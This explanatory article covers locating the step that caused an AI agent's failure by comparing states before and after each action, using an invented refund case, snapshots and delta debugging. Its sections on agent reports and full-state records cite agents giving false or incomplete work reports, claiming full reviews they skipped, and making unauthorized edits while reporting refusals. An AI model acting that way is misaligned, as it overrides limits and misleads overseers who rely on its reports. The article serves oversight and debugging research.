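# Finding the step that caused an AI agent's failure by comparing states before and after each action

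## What does it mean to say that one step caused an agent's failure?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as searching a knowledge base or sending a payment, reads the result, and then chooses what to do next. A step is one action together with its result, and a trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that trajectories often exceed 40 steps when an agent resolves an issue in a software project.

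A run fails when it ends without reaching the goal of its task. Many failures raise no error. For example, an agent may write a fluent closing message after putting a wrong number in a database, where it stays until somebody notices it. Researchers call the task of working out which step was responsible failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating this task for systems in which several agents take turns, so they try to identify the responsible agent as well as the step. With a single agent, only the step has to be identified.

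To describe what a step did, we have to describe what it changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes three things a step can change. The environment state is the contents of the files, databases, accounts and services that the agent can read or change. The process state is what running programs hold in memory, such as an open connection or the position of a random-number stream. The visible history is everything the agent sees when it chooses its next step, including messages, tool results and its own notes. A step can change one of these without changing the others.

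### An invented example: the €16 refund

In an invented example, a customer complains that an €80 order from an online shop arrived late. Under the shop's current policy, the customer gets 10% back, which is €8. The knowledge base still contains an older policy that paid 20%, or €16. A customer-service agent handles the complaint in seven steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Change in the environment state |
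|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the ticket | none |
| 2 | opens the outdated policy | none |
| 3 | reads the order | none |
| 4 | drafts a refund of €16 | a draft with the wrong amount appears |
| 5 | pays the refund out | €16 leaves the shop's account |
| 6 | e-mails the customer | a message announcing €16 goes out |
| 7 | closes the ticket | the ticket's status becomes "closed" |

Which step caused the failure? There are at least three defensible answers.

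Step 2 is the **decisive step**, the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. If the agent had opened the current policy and otherwise done the same things, it would have arrived at €8. Correcting the draft at step 4 would also have made the run succeed, but step 4 isn't the decisive step because it comes after step 2.

A step's state difference is the list of what the step added, removed or altered in the environment, found by comparing the state before and after it. The **first wrong change** is the earliest step whose state difference contains something a correct run would not have produced. Here, that is step 4. Step 2 does not qualify because the agent only read something. The wrong percentage entered the visible history, but no record in the shop changed.

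If the shop cannot recall a payout, step 5 is the **first unrecoverable step**, the earliest step after which no allowed action can still reach the goal. Before then, anyone could have deleted the draft. If the payment provider allows recalls, the first unrecoverable step in the same trajectory may instead be step 6, once the customer has read a promise of €16, or there may be none if the goal covers only the money.

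The useful answer depends on what one wants to do next. Someone repairing the agent needs step 2, because the fix is to delete the old policy or make the agent check a policy's date. Correcting only this draft would leave the next run reading the same outdated page. Someone assessing the damage needs step 4, because the records are undamaged before it and every change from then on needs checking. Someone trying to prevent the loss needs step 5, because an approval or a delay just before it would have provided a last chance to stop the loss, whatever had gone wrong earlier.

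Published work does not always separate these answers. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) prompts a judge model to find the earliest step "where valid upstream inputs are first corrupted into an abnormal result", to break ties in favour of the first point that blocks recovery, and to return a single step number. In the refund case, those two criteria point to different steps.

The word "unrecoverable" is similarly ambiguous. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical failure as the first unrecoverable one, and its annotators mark the earliest failure from which the agent *does not* recover. That would be step 2 here, because the agent never notices its mistake, even though it *could* have recovered at no cost for two more steps. A shop deciding where to require an approval needs the stricter sense, in which recovery is impossible.

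### The idea of cause behind the definitions

The idea of a decisive step relies on a counterfactual view of cause, in which a step caused the failure if the run would have succeeded with that step changed and everything before it kept the same. The other two answers also involve comparing the actual run with one that did not happen, either the correct run or the best run still available.

Zhang and colleagues give the decisive step a formal definition. Write a trajectory as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at time $t$, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the trajectory that results when a correct action replaces the mistake that agent $i$ made at time $t$. The mistake is decisive when

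$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts.

The notation doesn't specify what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the test very easy to pass, because a run will normally succeed if every action from time $t$ onwards is correct. The first mistake in the trajectory is then decisive almost by definition, even if the agent later repaired it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue after the correction, with no guarantee that the later actions are correct. The word "alone" in the definition of the decisive step above follows this more demanding version.

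In real runs, an agent can make a mistake that does not cause the run to fail. Barke and colleagues describe a run from Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, in which the coordinating agent recovered from the labelled mistake by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving a hallucinated file or path.

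A failed run may have no single decisive step. If the refund agent had opened the outdated policy and had also, independently, paid the wrong customer, correcting only one of these mistakes would not have rescued the run. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a decisive step *set*, the smallest group of steps whose joint correction would recover the expected outcome. Agents also choose their actions partly at random, so "would have succeeded" usually has to mean "would have succeeded more often". Passing the counterfactual test does not settle blame, because deleting the old policy before the run would have prevented the failure just as well as a more careful agent would have.

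### Symptoms and coincidences

A symptom is where a failure becomes visible. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the symptom of a coding failure may be a failing test or an error message, and the cause is an earlier step, such as a misread file, that made the symptom inevitable. The refund run has no error message, so its first symptom might be a bookkeeper's query two weeks later.

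Steps 5 and 6 follow sensibly from the draft, though they look wrong to anyone who knows the current policy. The e-mail announcing €16 is probably the easiest error to spot. Rafi and colleagues distinguish steps that introduce an error from later steps that only carry it forward, and a reader who stops at the first step that looks wrong can easily pick one of the later ones. The first visible sign of an error can appear long after the step that introduced it. In an example from Huo and colleagues, an agent misunderstands its instructions in the first step and shows no sign of trouble until it falls into an infinite loop.

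Other features of a run accompany failure without causing it. Suppose the shop's agent read the policy before the order in most failed refunds, but did the same in most successful ones. Reading the policy first would then be no evidence of what caused the failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that no label based on a finished transcript can distinguish a cause from something that co-occurs with failure. They cite an earlier catalogue of multi-agent failures, which reported that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that, on simulated customer-service tasks, failing runs were longer than successful ones for airline requests but slightly shorter for retail requests. Length helps somewhat in predicting failure on these tasks, but there is no reason to expect that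 cutting runs short would fix the airline agent.

### Failures in which no step does the harm

In a variant of the invented case, the agent reads the ticket, the current policy and the order, writes "your refund is on its way", and stops without issuing the refund. This is an omission failure, in which the agent stops or leaves something out and no single action does the harm. Someone comparing the states would find only a missing entry, not a wrong one, and the shop can still pay the €8 tomorrow.

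Naagarajan and Streif call a failure an omission if the agent stops while the goal is still reachable, and a harmful action if one of the agent's steps makes the goal unreachable. They apply the reference solution to a fresh database to get a target state, then look for the agent's earliest write after which the reference actions can no longer reach that state. Only 66 of their 596 failed runs (11.1%) contained such a step; the share was about 2% on retail tasks and nearly 40% on airline tasks. They call it the decisive step, but in the terms of the refund example it is closer to the first unrecoverable step. The two are not quite the same, because the test considers only the reference actions. A stray draft that none of those actions removes could count as fatal even if a clerk could easily delete it.

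For the other runs, they record the point where the agent gave up, which is either the hand-off to a human or the last use of a tool. They acknowledge that this is a convention. The 11% comes from one benchmark and should not be generalized to all agents, but it shows that the question of which step caused the failure can have no good answer for most of the failures being studied.

### Why the agent's account and the transcript are weak evidence

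The easiest sources to check, the agent's closing report and its answers to questions, can be accurate and still omit the cause of a failure. In the refund case, the agent might report, "I applied the late-delivery policy and refunded the customer." That is true, but it omits the one fact that matters, which is the version of the policy the agent applied.

Measurements on coding agents suggest that such gaps are common. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with logs of tool calls across 5,851 real sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary should leave out routine reading, but this makes it less useful for failure attribution, because the decisive step can be a piece of routine reading, as it is in the refund example. The paper also found that the further the agent had departed from its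 stated plan, the more its report drifted towards the plan.

Some reports are wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 work reports against the preceding records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database with missing tables, but its new routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user restarted the server, saw the same errors and complained. Both studies draw on the same collection of developer sessions, so they are not fully independent. A controlled experiment also found misleading reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve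 current models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those runs its final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

The transcript is better evidence than the agent's report because the surrounding software, not the agent, records the tool calls. But finding the cause of a failure in it is still hard. The three experts who labelled the Who&When runs marked 15% to 30% of their own annotations as uncertain. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on transcripts from the same collection. The models identified the labelled step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones.

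Agreement with a label shows only that readers agree. Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent many times from intermediate points of 47 failed runs to measure how its chance of success changed from step to step. Four frontier models had marked the first mistake in the same runs. At 107 of the 162 marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. This is strong evidence against trusting such marks, but the measurement depends on the agent's own habits. An agent that *always* opens the outdated policy has almost no chance of success from the start, so no fall would appear at step 2, even though correcting that step would save the run. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts.

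### Recording, comparing and rerunning

The alternative is to look at what the agent's actions changed. Software outside the agent saves a snapshot of the state before and after each step, and an analyst compares neighbouring snapshots to find where the state first went wrong. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), an experiment on database damage, scores each trial from the before-and-after difference under the rule that "the agent's account is never evidence". Once the comparison points to a suspected step, the analyst tests it by counterfactual replay, which means restoring the state before that step, changing the step, and letting the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) pairs each test with a placebo that repeats the procedure with the agent's original action, because some runs would succeed on a second try anyway. In the refund case, the comparison leads to the draft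 at step 4, and the history visible at that moment shows that the 20% came from the page opened at step 2. The analyst then restores the state before step 2, supplies the current policy, and checks whether the agent pays €8.

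## What has to be recorded so that states can be compared?

In the refund case, comparing states reveals the draft at step 4 only if the snapshots include the refund drafts table. If the shop had saved only its tickets, the first recorded change would have been when the ticket was closed at step 7. An operator therefore has to decide before a failure which parts of the environment to save, how often to save them, and which changes to ignore.

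### Computing a state difference

Databases are the easiest case because they consist of rows, and each row normally has a primary key, a value that identifies it for as long as it exists. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a benchmark of 224 office tasks on copies of four services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and judge each run by what changed in the databases behind them. If $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the contents of a table before and after the run, the difference has three parts:

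$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{del}} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, x') : x.\text{pk} = x'.\text{pk} \text{ and } x \neq x'\}.$$

The backslash means "in the first but not in the second", and pk is the primary key. The first two formulas only make sense if they compare keys, because comparing whole rows would count an edited row as an addition and a deletion as well as a modification.

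For step 4 of the refund run, the difference might look like this:

| Table | Change | Content |
|---|---|---|
| refunds | row added | refund R-907, order 5512, €16, status "draft" |
| tickets | row modified | "last updated" goes from 10:41:07 to 10:41:52 |

For a file system, the analyst compares the lists of file paths from before and after the action. Paths only in the later list are added files, and paths only in the earlier list are deleted files. For paths in both lists, the analyst compares hashes, which are short values computed from each file's contents. If the hashes differ and the file is text, a line-by-line comparison shows the exact edit. A renamed file looks like a deletion plus an addition unless the software also matches files by content. Some databases are stored in a single file, so a file comparison shows only that the file changed. The analyst has to open both copies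 and compare their rows to see what changed inside.

Some agents operate programs through the screen, as a person would. For these agents, it usually works better to compare the list of buttons, fields and texts that the browser or operating system keeps for a window than to compare screenshots pixel by pixel. A pixel comparison flags every clock tick and cursor blink. Both comparisons cover only what was on display. If the refund agent had the ticket open throughout, the screen could look identical before and after the payout. Screen captures are therefore better evidence of the visible history than of the environment state.

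### Which changes to ignore

Pysklo and colleagues compute $\text{Diff}(S_0, S_1)$ over all tables, where $S_0$ is the state at the start of a run and $S_1$ the state at the end. For each task they list the expected changes, with the table, type of change, required values and number of rows, and the fields to ignore. Changes that involve only ignored fields are allowed. Under a closed-world rule, any other change that doesn't match an expected one counts as a side effect and fails the run, even if the agent did everything the user asked for.

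In the refund case, the shop would expect one new refund of €8, one message to the customer and one closed ticket. The run breaks the rule because it contains a €16 refund, which is not one of the expected changes.

The ignored fields are mostly timestamps. A service records the current time whenever it writes to a row, so two correct runs never leave identical databases. Generated identifiers cause the same problem if the service picks them at random, because the refund called R-907 in one run might be R-3C1 in the next. These fields add only a little clutter when an analyst compares two moments of a single run, but they make every affected row look different when the analyst compares a failed run with a correct one or with a rerun from a saved state.

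Experiments can show which fields need filtering. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, replayed runs on separately prepared copies of the same database and checked what varied. Only timestamp columns did, and generated identifiers came out identical, so filtering timestamps was enough in that environment. If identifiers are random, the software has to rename them consistently, for example in order of creation. Dropping the identifier column isn't enough because other rows refer to it (the payout at step 5 has to include the ID of the refund it pays).

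Filtering is risky because a wrong change in an ignored field goes unnoticed. For example, a delivery deadline is a timestamp, and an agent that changes it may do real harm. The list of ignored fields should therefore name individual columns rather than exclude all dates and times.

### Why the record must cover the whole state

Khurdi shows how much a record can miss if it includes only the fields that matter for the task. The study ran nine models on twenty tasks in a simulated customer-service and IT department, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run started with a fresh database. After the run, the software saved the complete final state before the test environment deleted it, compared it with the starting state, and checked the changes against a list of permitted ones. The check did not use a language model.

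In the study's main task, the agent reaches a planned change to an IT system that needs approval from a committee, the Change Advisory Board. The agent should stop there. The underlying benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym, has its own success check for this task, which tests whether a related incident was reopened and whether the planned change still has the status "implement".

Three models that Khurdi reserved for the confirmatory part of the study caused damage in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of those runs, the agent left the status unchanged and edited something else, such as the description, the closing notes or the implementation plan. All 18 passed the benchmark's own check.

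The proportion depends on the models. Across all the results that Khurdi released, 21 of 58 damaging runs left the status untouched. All 21 passed the check, and the other 37 failed it. An edited description is also mild damage, since it can be reversed by pasting the old text back. Severity matters less for failure attribution, because even a small unauthorized edit can be the first wrong change, and a record of the status column alone would not contain it. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but reported a refusal, so its closing message would not have helped identify the change either.

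*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar gap with 11 models on 201 e-mail, calendar and ticket tasks. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also included a write that the user had not authorized. Much of this came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any write before a clarifying question counted as a violation. The figure was 4.1% on the unambiguous tasks.

That benchmark reconstructs the final state by replaying the successful writes from the tool-call log on the starting state. This takes less storage than saving whole databases, but it covers only the effects modelled for each tool. Suppose that closing a ticket in the refund case automatically sends the customer a survey. The log of the agent's calls would include the closing but not the survey. Pysklo and colleagues have a related gap, because their copies of the four services leave out internal side effects such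 as notifications. This is reasonable for scoring tasks, but in a real incident a notification may have caused the harm.

### From a Git commit to a full snapshot

Coding agents work mostly on files, and programmers already use Git to record the history of files. Git stores successive versions of a project's directory, called a repository. Each saved version is a commit, and a Git diff lists the lines that differ between two versions. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger that turns the agent's working directory into a Git repository and makes a commit after every tool call, so each step has its own diff. Connecting it to three existing agents required changing 39 to 42 lines of code per agent. In a study with twelve participants, the success rate at finding bugs in an agent's program was 17% with conventional tools and 60% with the debugger. The study was small, and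 the debugger also offers breakpoints and summarized logs, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the commits alone.

One of the three agents, RepairAgent, writes a possible fix into the code, tests it, and may remove it if the tests fail. A commit at the end of the step could miss this attempt, so Hutter and Pradel added another commit right after the agent writes the fix. Any before-and-after comparison can miss changes that are undone within a step. For example, if a script deletes a table and recreates it, the two snapshots may be identical.

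Git also doesn't record anything outside the repository. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) tested how much this matters. They built a repair task whose progress depends on a small database in a system directory, stopped it partway, and let new agents continue from three different starting points. Each agent could use up to 200,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

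- From the original state of the task, the agents succeeded in 0 of 5 attempts.
- With the Git diff applied, which restored the code but not the database, they again succeeded in 0 of 5.
- From a full snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated machine in which the agent works, they succeeded in 4 of 5. In the fifth attempt the database was there, but the agent overlooked a remaining change to its structure.

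On a second task, extract-elf, the ranking reversed. All the useful progress was in ordinary files, and agents that started from a Git diff or from replayed commands succeeded in 4 of 4 attempts. The full snapshots were missing nothing, but agents that started from them did worse because they often ran out of tokens, partly because they shared a token budget with the preceding run.

The experiment consisted of a handful of attempts with one inexpensive model on a database task built to make the point, and Graviet works for Daytona, whose sandboxes it used. It also measured whether an agent could resume work, not whether an analyst could find a mistake. But coverage matters for finding mistakes too, because comparing two snapshots that both omit a damaged database won't show the damage.

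The common levels of capture compare as follows:

| Record | Files in the repository | Other files and local databases | Memory of running programs | Remote services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit after each tool call | yes, except files Git is set to ignore | no | no | no |
| Snapshot of the file system | yes | yes | no | no |
| Full sandbox snapshot | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Full sandbox snapshot plus a log of remote writes | yes | yes | yes | only supported operations |

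The third column of the table matters mainly for reruns, which may need details such as the position of a random-number stream. The recorded files and memory also have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that otherwise a restored program may have in memory the contents of files that no longer exist.

Product descriptions don't always make clear what a snapshot covers. The DeltaBox sandbox saves both files and memory, but it leaves out files outside the task repository it manages. A database like the one in Graviet and Shah's repair task would be missing from its snapshots unless the operator placed it inside that repository.

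### What snapshots cost, and how often to take them

Copying an entire machine after every step is slow, and most of the copied data hasn't changed. Dong and colleagues found that a coding agent changes an average of 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data in one step. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty one on top for new edits, and it duplicates the running process so that the copy shares all unmodified memory. Saving a state takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the agent waits for the model's next answer. Restoring one takes 1.86 milliseconds.

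Three systems that save a whole virtual machine took 0.57 to 1.31 seconds per snapshot in the same tests, even though they also save memory incrementally. In two of them, saving and restoring took 41.5% and 46.3% of the total running time. The workload was a search that constantly returns to earlier states, so an operator who only records states would have less overhead.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, measured a situation closer to ordinary use, with a snapshot after every tool call and a single return to an earlier state at the end. They compared their incremental snapshots with full ones, relative to running without any:

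| Tasks | Added time, incremental snapshots | Added time, full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks on a remote database | 3% | not measured |

The figures are low partly because the models are slow. Much of the saving happens while the agent waits for an answer. A faster model would shorten that wait, so saving could delay the agent more.

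Storage can become the tighter limit. If DeltaBox keeps every saved process ready in memory, memory use grows 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. An operator who records states only for later comparison doesn't need instant restores and can move old snapshots to disk. The amount written to disk then depends on how much the agent edits. In DeltaBox, editing a file of 128 to 256 KiB wrote about 174 KiB to disk.

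An operator can take snapshots at every step, at every write, or only before risky actions. Taking them at every step of the seven-step refund run produces eight snapshots, including the initial one. The operator doesn't have to judge which steps matter, and the extra running time of 1% to 3% is practical wherever the agent works in a sandbox with incremental snapshots.

Saving only after writes reduces the eight snapshots to five, because the first three steps only read. Dong and colleagues found that 77% of the snapshots in their workload followed read-only steps. Recognizing a write is the difficult part. Their software treats a command as read-only if every part of it is on a list of harmless commands and no output goes into a file. It takes a full snapshot for any other command.

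A step that gets no snapshot still needs a log entry. The decisive step of the refund run is a read, and without the text the agent saw at step 2, nobody could tell where the 20% came from. DeltaBox repeats the skipped reads when it restores a state, which works for files inside the sandbox. But the shop's knowledge base may have changed by then, so the record should contain the result the agent originally received.

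If the shop takes snapshots only before risky actions, it might save one state at the start and one just before the payout. The difference between them includes the €16 draft, so the analyst knows that the wrong amount appeared in the first four steps but has to use the log of tool calls to find out which one. This option suits environments where each snapshot takes a lot of time or storage, but it requires somebody to list the risky actions correctly in advance.

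Switching on recording after the first incident and rerunning the task is rarely enough, because the rerun will probably go well. In Khurdi's study, no combination of model and task caused damage in every run. Among the 13 combinations that caused damage in the development phase, a single run caused no damage 80% of the time on average. In the smaller confirmatory phase, which had five such combinations, the average was 57.5%.

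### What a deployed system cannot capture

The people who run a test environment control all of it, but a deployed agent also writes to systems that others own. For example, a shop whose agent issues refunds can save its own refund table but not the payment provider's ledger. For the provider's side, the shop can record the request it sent, the response, and whatever the provider's API returns about the payment.

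If the operator controls the connection to a remote database, a log of writes can replace the snapshot. Guo and colleagues place a program between the agent and the database. Before each write, the program saves the old values of the affected rows, then carries out the write and records which keys were affected. This all happens in one transaction, so either every step takes effect or none does. Each request took about 1.3 times as long, but total running time rose by less than 0.3%. Their prototype handles only database commands and rejects any request it cannot reverse. The log is designed for undoing changes, which requires only the old values and keys. For a readable state difference, one would want to store the new values too.

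The refund ticket contains personal data, including a name, an address and perhaps a complaint about a medical product. Privacy rules may forbid keeping copies of this data in dozens of snapshots, even if other rules require the operator to retain some records. Replacing these fields with a hash that depends on a secret key partly solves the problem. The analyst can then tell that the address changed at step 4 without being able to read either version, but cannot fully restore the state from the snapshot.

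The gap that is hardest to notice arises when other people work in the same system. Pysklo and colleagues and Khurdi give every run its own database, so every change in the difference comes from the agent or something it set off. In the shop, a colleague may correct the delivery address on the same order while the agent is drafting the refund. The difference for step 4 then contains both changes, and a closed-world check would report the corrected address as the agent's side effect. Longer intervals between snapshots would capture more of these outside changes.

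Changes made by someone else between snapshots can cause worse mix-ups. Suppose the agent had drafted the correct €8 and a colleague, working from the old policy, had changed it to €16 before the next snapshot. The comparison would show a new €16 draft at step 4, and the agent would get the blame. If instead the agent had made the mistake and the colleague had corrected it before the next snapshot, the comparison would show nothing wrong.

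Pausing the agent during a snapshot doesn't stop other users from changing the data. Guo and colleagues freeze the sandbox and wait for unfinished tool calls, but they can guarantee a consistent state only by assuming that nobody else changes the data the agent can read or write. That assumption doesn't hold for a shared customer database, which other people change every working day.

A more promising approach is to give the agent its own database account and keep the database's log of who changed what and when. The analyst can then remove changes that other accounts made. But this can also remove effects of the agent's actions, because an action may trigger an automatic job that runs under a system account, such as the survey sent when a ticket closes. The analyst therefore needs the complete difference between the two states as well as the agent's own logged writes. For each change that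 isn't among those writes, a person has to find out whether someone else made it or the agent's action caused it indirectly.

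## How does comparing states point to a step?

Comparing the snapshots from before and after every step gives an analyst a list of differences, one of which may show where the run went wrong. Software engineers had to locate errors in the same way long before AI agents existed, because an ordinary program also passes through a series of states and can go wrong well before it crashes.

### Delta debugging

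Andreas Zeller introduced delta debugging in 1999 to automatically narrow down why a program fails. The method needs a run that fails, a run that succeeds, and a test that distinguishes the two outcomes. It then tries mixtures of the two runs until it isolates a small difference that determines whether the failure occurs.

*Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) applies delta debugging to program states, meaning a running program's variables and their values at one moment. Its main example is the GNU C compiler, which translates C code into machine code and crashed on one short piece of code. Delta debugging removed parts of that code and compiled the rest. After 21 tests, which took about two seconds, it narrowed the cause to the characters "+1.0".

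Deleting those characters avoids the crash but doesn't repair the compiler. To find out how they caused the crash, Zeller ran the compiler twice, once with "+1.0" and once without, and paused both runs at the same point. He copied some values from the failing run into the passing run, let it continue, and checked whether it crashed.

Suppose the two paused states differ in $n$ places. Applying the difference $\delta_i$ means giving the $i$-th differing variable in the passing run its value from the failing run. For any set $c$ of differences, $\text{test}(c)$ is pass, fail or unresolved (for example, if the program crashes in some other way). The algorithm looks for two sets with

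$$c_{\text{pass}} \subseteq c_{\text{fail}}, \qquad \text{test}(c_{\text{pass}}) = \text{pass}, \qquad \text{test}(c_{\text{fail}}) = \text{fail},$$

and brings them closer together until it can no longer narrow the gap by adding or removing a single difference. The differences that are in $c_{\text{fail}}$ but not in $c_{\text{pass}}$ are the cause it reports. If every test gives a clear pass or fail, about $\log_2 n$ tests are enough. If nearly all tests are unresolved, the number can grow to $n^2 + 3n$.

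Zeller repeated this at several points in the run and got a chain of causes. The "+1.0" led to an addition operator in the compiler's internal representation of the code, the operator led to a cycle in a tree structure, and the cycle crashed the compiler.

A memory address from the failing run may hold different data in the passing run, so copying the address across can crash the compiler for a reason unrelated to the original failure. Zeller therefore compared the states as graphs, in which an address appears as a link between two values.

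### What carries over to agents

The relevant value is easier to find in an agent's run than in a compiler's. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, shows a single state of the compiler with 42,991 variables. The refund agent changes only a few database rows in its whole run, so little searching is needed. The remaining task is to find the step that put the value there.

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, argue that analysing a finished run can rule out a cause but "only testing can show its presence". The same applies to agents, so comparing states can suggest which step caused the failure, but a rerun has to test it.

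A suspected cause can be useful even if it hasn't been tested. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) compare passing and failing tests of a faulty program and list, in order, where the failing ones diverge. They gave these lists to five program-repair agents. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, the agents resolved 70.9% of issues, up from 48.5% without the lists. A list from an unrelated issue did not help. Smytzek and colleagues note that their method does not prove causation, which would require experiments that alter the program's state. They also diagnose failures in the program, not in the agent repairing it.

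Copying values from one run into another is much harder with agents. Zeller could pause both compiler runs at the same line of code, but two agent runs have no common line to pause at. A successful run of a refund agent might read the order before the policy, or take nine steps instead of seven. The analyst would have to match the runs by content, for instance at the point where a refund first appears.

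The mixed state may also be inconsistent. If the analyst copies the €16 draft into the successful run's database, the agent in that run can still see the policy with 10% in its history, so it may correct the draft. The refund number R-907 may also belong to another order in that database, which is the same problem as with the copied memory address.

Zeller also requires runs to be deterministic, so that repeating an experiment gives the same result. An agent chooses partly at random, so the analyst has to repeat each test several times, and every repetition requires a series of model calls. Delta debugging that takes seconds on a compiler, with dozens of tests, could take hours on an agent.

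### The refund run as a list of differences

Comparing neighbouring states within a single run avoids these problems because it doesn't require mixing two runs. The table lists the differences for the refund example, excluding timestamps, alongside what a correct run would have written.

| Step | State difference | Correct run |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | empty | empty |
| 4 | refund R-907 added: €16, status "draft" | refund added: €8, status "draft" |
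| 5 | R-907: status goes from "draft" to "paid" | the same |
| 6 | one message added, announcing €16 | one message added, announcing €8 |
| 7 | ticket: status goes from "open" to "closed" | the same |

The difference between the states before and after step 5 contains nothing wrong, because a correct run would have changed the status in the same way. The row contains the wrong amount, but step 5 didn't write it. Someone who checks each difference separately would therefore clear step 5, even though the shop loses the money at that step. If they checked the complete state after each step instead, they would find every state wrong from step 4 onwards.

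The final state contains two wrong values, the amount of the refund and the amount in the message. To get from a wrong final value to a step, the analyst works backwards:

1. Find the step after which the value became wrong and stayed wrong. For the refund this is step 4, because step 5 changed only the status. For the message it is step 6.
2. Check whether the same value already existed elsewhere in the state before that step. Before step 6, the refund row contained €16, so the agent probably took the number from there. Before step 4, no record contained it.
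3. If the value did exist, repeat the procedure with the record that held it. If not, stop.

Both trails end at step 4, which is the first wrong change. The link between the message and the refund row is a guess, though, because equal values can have different origins. The agent may have calculated the €16 in the message separately, using the outdated policy. In that case, correcting the draft alone would have left the message wrong.

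The procedure also assumes that somebody can recognize a wrong value, which is simple in the refund case.

### Binary search over the snapshots

Checking a state can take a lot of work if a person has to read it or a large test suite has to run on it. In that case it helps to check as few states as possible. The refund run has seven candidate steps. The state before step 1 is right and the state after step 7 is wrong, so somewhere in between the state changes from right to wrong. The analyst checks a state near the middle and discards the half that cannot contain the change:

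| State checked | Result | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| after step 4 | wrong | steps 1 to 4 |
| after step 2 | right | steps 3 and 4 |
| after step 3 | right | step 4 |

The search needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ checks for $n$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up, so seven steps need at most three checks and forty need at most six. If a coding agent's software makes a Git commit after every tool call, Git's `bisect` command can run this search automatically.

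The search is this short because the snapshots have a fixed order. The state after step 4 contains the effects of steps 1 to 4, so there is no need to test combinations of steps. Cleve and Zeller searched 8,721 changes to a debugger's source code for the one that had broken it. Their algorithm had no information about which changes depended on each other, and most combinations it tried didn't produce a usable program. It needed 470 tests, or 97 after they grouped the changes by function. If every change had depended on the earlier ones, binary search would have needed at most 14 tests.

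Binary search assumes that a state stays wrong once it goes wrong. Zeller warns that a later action may mask or correct a wrong value before anyone observes it. Suppose an agent enters a wrong address at step 2, corrects it at step 3, and enters a wrong amount at step 5. A check after step 4 finds nothing wrong, so the search moves to the later steps and ends at step 5 without examining step 2.

Skipping step 2 may do no harm in this case, because the agent repaired that mistake. But if the agent makes and repairs several mistakes during a run, the search can end at any step where the state changes from right to wrong, which may not be the earliest such step or the one whose error survived to the end. If software can check a state with little computation, checking every state is safer.

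A check for wrong states also has to detect damage while tolerating missing work. After step 3 of the refund run, the customer has no refund yet, so the state differs from the desired final state even though nobody has made a wrong change. A check that compares each snapshot with the desired final state would mark every unfinished state as wrong, including the one before step 1. Coding tasks have the same problem, because the tests that a finished repair should pass usually fail before the agent starts.

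### Steps that only read

The table of differences also shows that the method can miss a decisive step that doesn't change the environment, which is its main limit. In the refund run, step 2 is decisive, but its difference is empty because the agent only read a page. Tracing values through the environment and binary search over snapshots both end at step 4 instead, however complete the snapshots are.

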